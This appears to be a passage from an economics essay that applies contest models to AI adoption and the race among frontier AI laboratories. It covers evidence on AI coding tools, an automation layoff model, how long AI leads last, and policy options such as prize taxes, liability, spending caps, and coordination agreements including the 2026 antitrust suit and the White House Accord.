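Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move from human to electronic trading made trading cheaper overall. But most of the savings seem to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before much of the increase in speed that Budish and colleagues measured. It is also hard to see who, other than the firm that trades first, gains when a price is corrected in 7 milliseconds instead of 97. The benefits are a good argument for automated trading but a weaker one for the latest increases in speed.

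Latency arbitrage is an imperfect comparison for AI delegation. A simple program can recognise an arbitrage opportunity, so a firm loses little judgement by removing people from the decision. A firm that lets AI negotiate contracts loses more judgement. It also competes on quality as well as speed, and customers may value that quality.

The recent paper *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* models slower forms of trading in which AI predicts returns. In the model, the prize shrinks as more firms pursue it, because trading on a pattern in prices makes the pattern disappear. The model implies that when 70 percent of institutions use AI, the excess return from a typical pattern halves in about 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI. The paper's tests use simulated funds and portfolios matched to real data sources, so they cannot show that actual returns now fade this quickly.

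### More software, but not more use

Software is a better guide to what happens when AI increases the output of ordinary businesses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Comparing them with apparent non-adopters from the same week would have been misleading, because many of those may have been using AI privately.

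The study covered three generations of tools: programs that complete a line as the developer types, interactive agents that work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents that complete a task alone. Developers who adopted all three made 180 percent more code changes. They worked on 50 percent more projects and put out only 30 percent more releases, meaning finished versions that others can use. The table shows how the effect of interactive agents alone shrinks as work gets closer to release.

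| Output | Increase from interactive agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Recorded code changes | 109% |
| Proposals for others to review | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

Developers may adopt an AI tool as they start a busy period, which would exaggerate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two products that don't use AI. Activity also jumped after developers adopted these, but the lasting increase was zero for one and 23 percent for the other. Busy periods are therefore unlikely to explain most of the increase seen with AI tools.

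Comparing 180 percent with 30 percent slightly overstates the gap. Autonomous agents can't publish releases, so the researchers did not estimate their effect on releases, and the 30 percent reflects only the two earlier generations of tools. Those tools raised the number of code changes by about 140 percent, so the gap is still large.

Demirer and colleagues then checked whether people were using more software. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new applications a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Google's stores for Android apps and Chrome browser extensions also had more new releases than at the start of 2025. Yet total use of each month's new applications in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, was flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about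 79 to 86 percent.

#### A fixed pool of users, or something else

These results look like a contest for a fixed prize. Developers produce far more applications, but the number of users stays the same, so each new application gets fewer users.

However, a fixed pool of users cannot easily explain the first part of the gap, because most of the extra code was never released to them. Demirer and colleagues attribute this loss to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, AI output and human effort are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code adds little unless people also put in more effort. The company that He and colleagues studied had the same problem when AI-written changes had to wait for reviewers.

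A fixed pool also doesn't fully explain why the use of new applications stayed flat. Suppose people have a fixed amount of time for apps and spend 10 percent of it on new ones. If the number of new apps doubles and they are as appealing as before, people should shift time to them from older apps, raising the new apps' share to about 18 percent (20 out of 110). For their total use to stay flat, the additional apps must be less appealing, or people must rarely find them.

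AI may have encouraged people to publish apps that were not worth finishing before, or good new apps may be hard to find because search results and recommendations have a limited number of places. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is true. The second would imply a fixed-prize contest in which the prize is visibility rather than total demand for software.

Demirer and colleagues' evidence on value to users is also limited. Someone who builds an app for a family or a small club may value it highly even if it never gets ten ratings. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, and they end in early 2026, perhaps too soon for new applications to attract users. Demirer and colleagues observe that newer tools help with later stages of the work. If this continues, more of the extra code should reach release, and the shortage of users may matter more.

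### When automation shrinks demand

AI may also reduce the prize by putting customers out of work. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers also buy its products. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the wage savings. The worker then spends less, but the firm bears only part of the lost revenue because the rest falls on other firms in the industry.

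Let S be the saving from automating one job and D the spending that the industry loses as a result. Each further job is harder to automate than the last, and k measures how quickly the difficulty grows. The n firms are identical and share the industry's revenue equally, so each bears D/n of the loss from its own decision. Each firm automates a share of its jobs equal to

(S − D/n) / k

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and automate a share equal to (S − D)/k. Each formula applies when its result is between 0 and 1.

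Suppose a worker costs 100 and AI can do the job for 30, so S is 70. Workers who lose their jobs recover 30 percent of their income elsewhere, and they spend half of their income on the industry's products. D is then 35, because each displaced worker loses 70 and would have spent half of that on the industry's products. Let k be 100. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use these proportions as an illustration. The last column shows how much profit rises per original job, compared with no automation.

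| Number of firms | Share of jobs automated | Gain in profit per original job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6 |
| 7 | 65% | 1.6 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 |

A single firm bears the whole loss in demand and stops automating at the level that maximizes its profits. As the number of firms grows, they automate more and gain less, until they gain nothing from automation. Their workers also lose income at each step. A firm's best choice in this model does not depend on what its rivals do, so it gains nothing by waiting to see whether they hold back.

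The firms can end up worse off than before AI. If AI costs 70 instead of 30, automating a job saves 30 but reduces the industry's revenue by 35. If automation is not difficult at all (k = 0), two or more firms would each automate every job and lose 5 per job.

In the earlier contest with b equal to −1, a shrinking prize makes rivals more cautious because a firm that makes more effort takes a larger share of the smaller prize, and so bears the full loss it causes. In the layoff model, the firms always split revenue equally, so most of the loss a firm causes falls on the others.

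In one extension of the model, better AI makes the problem worse. If an AI system produces more than the worker it replaces, a firm that automates faster than its rivals can sell more and gain market share. When all firms automate faster, their shares stay the same, and the industry's total revenue does not rise because prices fall as output grows. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that customers then get more goods for their money, a benefit their measure of welfare leaves out.

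#### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that much of the income displaced workers lose is not replaced. If they moved into better-paid jobs, automation would increase demand and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this less likely, because workers displaced in the past have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. The basic model also assumes that the firms' owners spend none of their extra profit on the industry's products. The problem is smaller if they spend some of it, or if wages fall, because lower wages reduce the saving from automation.

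The example also assumes that workers spend half of their income on their own industry's products. For most real industries, the share is tiny. Call centre staff buy very little from companies that run call centres, so those companies would lose little revenue even if all of them automated. Other industries would lose most of the workers' spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a model with one industry understates the total damage, which may be right for the economy as a whole. But because an industry that automates would bear little of the loss itself, its firms would gain much less from jointly limiting automation than the table suggests.

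The paper does not claim that this is already happening on a large scale. It suggests testing for it by looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, since cheaper production should normally raise profits. That test would not be enough, because two firms that both pay for AI to win a fixed amount of business also end up with lower profits, and they may cut staff as well. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether layoffs had reduced the industry's sales.

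### How long an AI lead lasts

For the companies and countries that develop AI, the size of the prize depends on how long a lead lasts. Suppose a lead brings an extra profit of 10 a year and the developer discounts future income at 10 percent a year. If the lead is permanent, it is worth 100. If the extra profit fades at 30 percent a year, the lead is worth 25. With r = 1, two equal developers would together spend 50 to win the permanent lead and 12.5 to win the temporary one.

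The economist Jason Furman doubts that a commercial lead will last. He says in an interview, *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), that the race has no finish line. He compares it to building ever faster cars when most drivers don't care whether the top speed is 100 or 500 miles an hour. Earlier internet companies kept their leads because people had to join the network their friends used. A person who uses Claude loses nothing if a friend uses ChatGPT, and switching between the two has so far been fairly easy. Furman also expects the United States and China to keep copying each other's advances.

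He makes an exception for national security. In cybersecurity and espionage, the second-best model may not work at all, so even a short lead could be valuable.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, examines what could make a lead permanent. It simulates two economies, one of which starts with an advantage in AI for between 3 and 24 months. Copying tends to close the gap. Three kinds of feedback can widen it:

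- Better AI may speed up the development of the next system.
- Wider use may produce data and experience that improve the technology, which then encourages still wider use.
- Extra income may pay for more computing hardware.

In about a fifth of the simulations, the forces that close the gap were strong enough for the follower to catch up eventually. This share hardly changed with the length of the head start. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of the simulations, depending on the head start and how quickly investment could respond. AI that sped up its own development was present in 96 percent of these cases.

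These percentages are not probabilities. The simulations drew the rate at which a technology gap grows or shrinks by itself from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. In five eighths of the draws, the gap therefore tended to grow even before any other feedback. The upper limit rests partly on simple assumptions, including that a quarter of the leader's faster software progress would be unavailable to its rival. Sytsma presents the ranges as exploratory and calls some of them speculative. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that it works reliably.

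Furman and Sytsma therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Furman describes a market in which customers can switch and rivals can copy, and Sytsma's model also predicts that leads fade when copying is strong enough. The open question is whether AI will speed up its own development faster than rivals can catch up. Until there is good evidence that it will, it seems unwise to assume that the prize is a permanent commercial lead, though it could be.

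Even when leads are temporary, constant racing of the kind Furman describes could keep total spending high, as in Deng and colleagues' model of an incumbent and a challenger.

### What investment figures leave out

Sweet reports that the United States and China are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. These totals alone do not give the dissipation rate, which also depends on the unknown value of the prize. Even an investment this large could be a small fraction of that value.

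Much of the money would also be worth spending without a rival, because a developer would still need data centres to serve its customers. Suppose two developers competing for a prize of 100 each invest 100. If all of that counts as contest spending, the dissipation rate is 2. If each would have spent 60 anyway, and another 15 paid for buildings and equipment that keep their value whoever wins, only 25 each is contest spending and the rate is 0.5. Published accounts do not divide investment this way, and the developers themselves may not know how much they would have spent without rivals.

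Spending also depends on how large developers expect the prize to be. Furman notes that AI companies' valuations and capital spending are what one would expect if a single winner were going to take most of the market. Suppose two developers believe that a prize is worth 200 when it is really worth 100. At r = 1, each spends 50, so their combined spending is half the prize they expected but all of the actual prize. Total spending in equilibrium would also be 100 if they were right about a starting prize of 100 and each unit of effort added 0.5 to it, as in the first table of this section, but they would then keep 50 between them.

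Investment figures can also be too low, because they omit effort that involves no purchase, such as cutting human review. Losers' spending is hard to find because a firm that loses a contract rarely publishes what it spent on the bid. Aquilina and colleagues could count failed attempts because the London Stock Exchange had a record of every message.

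## Rules that reduce the spending

Nobody knows how much of the prize AI adopters spend, but the formula for equilibrium spending shows which rules would reduce it. Equal rivals together spend r(n − 1)V/n, so a rule can lower spending by shrinking the prize (V), making the contest less decisive (r) or limiting the number of rivals (n). The cost of effort (c) isn't in the formula, so taxing effort doesn't change the total spent, but it does change where the money goes. The table compares four rules for two firms competing for a prize of 100 with r equal to 1.

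| Rule | Firms' total spending | Real resources used | Firms' combined profit | Government revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Share half the prize equally | 25 | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| Tax the prize at 50 percent | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Halve decisiveness | 25 | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| Tax effort at 100 percent | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

The last three columns add up to 100 in every row, so whatever the firms don't waste goes to them or to the government.

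### Shrinking the prize

If a rule divides a fraction z of the prize equally among the n rivals, each gets zV/n however much it spends and competes only for the remaining (1 − z)V. Spending therefore falls by the fraction z. With half the prize shared, each firm spends 12.5 instead of 25, and its expected profit rises from 25 to 37.5.

The guaranteed share also attracts more firms. If entry costs 4, five firms enter an ordinary contest for 100 and spend the whole prize on entering and competing. If half the prize is split equally among the entrants, thirteen firms can enter profitably. They spend about 46 on competing and 52 on entering, so the rule saves almost nothing unless it also limits who can claim a share.

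A tax on the prize reduces spending by the same amount without attracting anyone. An ordinary profit tax doesn't reduce spending if firms can deduct what they spend on the contest and get refunds for losses. With a tax at rate t, each firm's payoff becomes (1 − t)(pᵢV − cxᵢ). The same effort maximises this payoff at any tax rate below 100 percent, so the two firms would still spend 50.

Firms could also agree in advance to give up part of the prize. Under a windfall clause, AI developers promise to share exceptionally large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that developers gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. A clause introduced after the race has begun can still benefit both the developers and society.

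#### Taxes and second prizes in a race for AGI

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, propose a tax on whoever creates AGI. The teams in their main model maximise their chance of success, subject to breaking even on average. With two teams, each team's chance is

aᵢxᵢ / (bᵢ + x₁ + x₂)

where aᵢ is the highest chance it could achieve and bᵢ measures the difficulty of the research. The strongest team invests until its expected winnings only just cover its costs, and weaker teams stay out.

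Suppose the prize is 100, each unit of effort costs 1, and the strongest team has a = 0.4 and b = 10. It invests 30 and has a 30 percent chance of success. A 50 percent tax on the prize cuts its investment to 10 and its chance of success to 20 percent. At 75 percent, it invests nothing. The tax has a stronger effect here than under Tullock's rule because it shrinks the prize without making the research any easier.

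Naudé and Dimitri would tax a safer AGI at a lower rate. But the teams in their model choose only how much to invest, so the model cannot show whether the tax would make them more careful. The government might also be unable to collect a tax on a disastrous AGI.

Naudé and Dimitri also suggest a second prize for advanced AI that falls short of AGI. Suppose it is worth 40 and the team's highest chance of getting it is 50 percent. The team then invests 50 instead of 30, and its chance of creating AGI rises from 30 to 33 percent. The team has to work for this second prize, whereas an equal share reduces spending because rivals get it without effort. Naudé and Dimitri expect the extra investment to improve the research, though they acknowledge that a greater chance of AGI makes public control more urgent.

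The government could pay for such intermediate results through procurement and write safety requirements into the contracts. Naudé and Dimitri think this would also help coordinate the research, but concede that it would essentially nationalise AGI.

### Making the contest less decisive

Budish, Cramton and Shim measured latency arbitrage in their 2015 paper and also made the best-known proposal for reducing decisiveness, the frequent batch auction. Most exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so a lead of a few millionths of a second decides who trades. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange instead collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and executes them together at a single price.

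When news makes an offer out of date, several fast traders may try to buy at the old price within the same interval. They now have to outbid each other, which pushes the price up towards its new level and removes most of the profit. The firm that made the offer also has more time to withdraw it.

If trades are made in auctions held every tenth of a second, a lead of 10 millionths of a second matters only when news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, so that the faster trader makes the auction and the slower one misses it. This happens one time in 10,000, so firms would have much less reason to pay for such a small lead.

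A tenth of a second is still far too short for a person to check a trade, but a buyer of ordinary services could use longer intervals, for example by opening all quotations at noon the next day. A firm that answers within a minute would then have no advantage over one that spends the afternoon checking its figures. In the earlier review model, two firms that would each lose 20 by reviewing nothing keep full review if dropping it would raise their strength by less than 80 percent. A deadline could bring that increase below 80 percent, though skipping review would still let a firm bid for more contracts.

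#### Decisiveness between AI laboratories

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, halving decisiveness reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. Halving the prize's share of what the laboratories stand to gain has the same effect, because the risk depends only on the product of the two. Tullock's formula multiplies r by V, so halving either one has the same effect there too.

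The paper also considers laboratories that publish every advance in capability immediately. None of them can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each laboratory's research also moves all of them forward, which gives it a reason to take the full danger into account. They slow to the pace they would choose together, at which the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent. Real publication would achieve less, because laboratories release findings late and keep some private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, which publication would help.

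### Taxing effort

A tax on effort at rate t raises its cost from c to c(1 + t). Rivals still pay r(n − 1)V/n² each, including the tax, so they buy 1/(1 + t) times as much effort. At a rate of 100 percent, each of our two firms still pays 25, of which 12.5 goes to the government. The tax halves the resources they use without reducing their expected profits.

This works only if all rivals pay. If only one of the two firms pays, its chance of winning falls to one in three and its expected profit falls from 25 to 11, while its rival's rises to 44. A country that taxed only its own developers would put them at the same disadvantage.

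The tax also has to cover every important kind of effort. Suppose dropping all review helps a firm compete as much as 10 of computing power, but the resulting errors cost the firm 20. Without the tax, each firm keeps full review and spends 25 on computing power. A 150 percent tax raises the cost of the equivalent computing power from 10 to 25, which is more than the 20 a firm loses by dropping review. Both firms then drop all review and stop buying computing power, so the government collects nothing. The firms' combined losses fall from 50 to 40, but if the errors cost outsiders as much as they cost the firms, the total waste rises to 80.

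#### The price of computing power

Developers also need computing power for safety research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model rivals who divide it between performance and safety. More performance improves a rival's chance of winning, and a disaster harms everyone. Production follows two rules:

performance = B · (computing for performance)^β

odds of avoiding disaster = A · (computing for safety)^α / performance^θ

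Here A and B measure productivity, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The exponent θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. If the rivals are identical, a higher price of computing power increases safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer doubles both uses of computing power. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by 29 percent, because performance grows faster than the developer can make it safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by 19 percent. Expensive computing power therefore makes disaster less likely when θ is 2, but more likely when θ is 0.5.

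A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster very unlikely, because rivals can hardly compete with that developer and it can concentrate on safety. This assumes that a developer wants performance only to beat its rivals. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely by leading rivals to neglect safety to keep up.

When one developer fears a disaster more than its rival does, subsidising the less careful rival may be safer than subsidising the more careful developer. The subsidy reduces the pressure on the rival, and the more careful developer won't compromise much on safety. Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove them.

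### Limiting effort

A government could instead require human review. In the earlier example, each of the two firms would lose 50 if it reviewed none of its decisions. Without a rule, each leaves half its decisions unreviewed, loses 25 and keeps 25. If a law limits the unreviewed share to 20 percent, each loses 10 and keeps 40, and their chances of winning stay even.

The saving shrinks if firms can compete in another way, such as by buying computing power. Suppose it costs 60 to buy enough computing power to help a firm as much as dropping all review would. Without the law on review, the firms don't buy any. With it, each firm spends 13 on computing power, loses 10 to errors, and keeps only 27. If the same amount of computing power costs 125 or more, the firms buy none even with the law and keep the full saving. In both cases, the law reduces the harm to outsiders from unreviewed decisions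 by 60 percent.

A firm can also gain by breaking the law secretly. If its rival still leaves 20 percent of decisions unreviewed, the firm does best to leave about 43 percent unreviewed, which raises its expected profit from 40 to 46.8. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, a fine of 68 would remove this gain. Careful review is harder to enforce, since a firm can comply on paper by having people approve everything they see.

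#### When a cap raises spending

A cap on each rival's spending can increase total spending when the rivals are unequal, as Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale showed in a 1998 article on political lobbying. Suppose two firms compete in an all-pay auction for a prize that one values at 100 and the other at 25. Without a cap, they spend about 15.6 in total on average, because the weaker firm usually spends nothing.

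Now suppose neither firm can bid more than 12. The stronger firm can no longer outbid its rival, so the weaker firm can get an even chance of winning by also bidding 12. Its expected winnings are 12.5, slightly more than its bid. Total spending rises to 24. A cap of 5 would reduce it to 10, while a cap between 12.5 and 25 would leave average spending the same as with no cap.

The increase can be larger when rivals have different costs. If both firms value the prize at 100 but one pays 1 per unit of effort and the other pays 4, a cap of 12 units raises their total spending from 25 to 60. In a lottery with the same costs, a cap of 10 units raises it only from 32 to about 33. Limits on computing power or autonomy could therefore make weaker developers compete harder, particularly when a small lead decides the winner.

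### Making firms pay for harm

Liability reduces harm just as a tax reduces resource use. In the review model, total harm is r(n − 1)V/(ns), where s is the share of the harm that a firm bears. If courts raise that share from a quarter to a half, total harm in the earlier example falls from 200 to 100. The two firms still bear 50 between them, but outsiders' losses fall from 150 to 50.

Victims often can't prove who harmed them. If they receive compensation in only one case in four, damages would have to be four times the harm to make firms bear its full expected cost. Even high damages have little effect on a firm that can't pay them. Compulsory insurance could pay some of what the firm can't and give the insurer a reason to inspect the firm's review.

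No court could make a developer pay for a catastrophe that destroys both the developer and its victims. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* shows what perfect liability between laboratories might achieve. If each of three laboratories took into account all the danger its own research adds, instead of a third of it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the contest would reduce it to 12 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, however, the paper's figures imply that perfect liability would reduce it to about 8 percent, compared with about 10 percent for removing the contest.

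### Fewer rivals and a public laboratory

When r = 1, reducing the number of firms from five to two cuts total spending on a prize of 100 from 80 to 50. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can also make a race to AGI safer. According to a summary by UChicago Harris, Dziuda favours having fewer competitors and giving them enough support to pursue both safety and capability.

In this model, whether restricting computing power makes a race safer depends on the number of firms, while in the model by Jensen and colleagues it depends on the technology. A government therefore needs to know about both before it imposes such a restriction.

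Limiting the number of firms also creates a new prize, the licence to compete. If only two firms may compete for the 100, each expects a profit of 25, so the two licences are worth 50 together. Firms will lobby for them, as Krueger's importers competed for licences. If they spend more than 30 on lobbying, they spend more than the limit saved. An auction would avoid much of this waste, since the winning bids go to the government. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, cites critics who similarly warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect established firms and their rents.

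Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a publicly supported project that puts safety ahead of speed. It could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to slow down. They find that a private firm could have a similar influence if it convincingly committed to caution.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* suggests that one cautious laboratory would have limited influence. In its model of three laboratories, when one almost stops capability research, the other two reduce the share of computing power they devote to it from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if it applied to all three. A public laboratory might achieve less, since it would be an additional developer and could bring its own dangers.

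### Agreements to hold back

Rivals can also agree to spend less. If our two firms agree to spend 10 each instead of 25, their combined profit rises from 50 to 80. At a unit cost of 1, their total effort falls from 50 to 20. If each unit of effort is worth 0.5 to customers, customers lose 15, but society as a whole gains 15. If each unit is worth 1.5, customers lose 45 and society loses 15. When effort harms outsiders, the agreement benefits them too.

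Competition authorities face a trade-off with AI. Slower development could spare companies a wasteful race and reduce the risk of catastrophe, but customers would wait longer for better products.

#### The antitrust suit of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. The four want to represent subscribers nationwide.

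The suit also cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described the pressure not to slow down alone. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Amodei's essay asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety. The executives made their statements in public, so the dispute is about whether those statements amount to an agreement. As of the September reports, no court had ruled on that allegation.

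The plaintiffs' distinction matters because firms may be able to hold back without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can keep to a safe pace because it can see and respond to what its rival does. A law requiring companies to disclose the systems they use internally could therefore help them each decide separately to slow down. In *Racing to Ruin*, however, faster news sometimes makes it harder for firms to stop together.

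*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a broker that arranges for laboratories to share computing power and data. Sharing speeds up progress and so raises the risk of catastrophe, and the broker would charge a fee to cover that added risk. Laboratories would use the broker because direct deals cost more to negotiate and check, and because laboratories that bypassed it could lose access to later deals. The fee could discourage reckless cooperation, but the money would be of little use after a catastrophe. The broker might also need legal protection, because it would arrange cooperation between competitors.

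#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the President. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes the accord's four layers: controls that monitor each company's models, an internal team that makes sure those controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

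Companies don't have to publish their audit results. The accord doesn't rule out making the four layers law later, which would make them binding but still let each company choose its own speed.

In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up. Better safety work could reduce the danger, but laboratories would respond by racing faster. If each laboratory had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. If a common limit on capability research also applied, the chance would be about 4 percent. These figures depend on the assumed starting risk, and the model doesn't measure how well audits work.

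A common limit would need stronger enforcement than the accord has, since any laboratory could gain by secretly exceeding it. It might also need a different legal basis. The companies already plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the paper notes that this may raise antitrust concerns. US guidance on standard-setting weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. The paper supports treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output, but it does not show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

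#### Restraint between states

Agreements between states avoid the antitrust problem, but there is no court to enforce them. In a RAND model of the race to AGI, states have reasons to speed up until they can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks.

A promise to keep people involved in military decisions would also be hard to check. Each state could gain speed by secretly reducing human review, just as the firms could. States can use satellites to count each other's missiles, but not to tell whether an officer had time to question an AI system's recommendation before acting on it.
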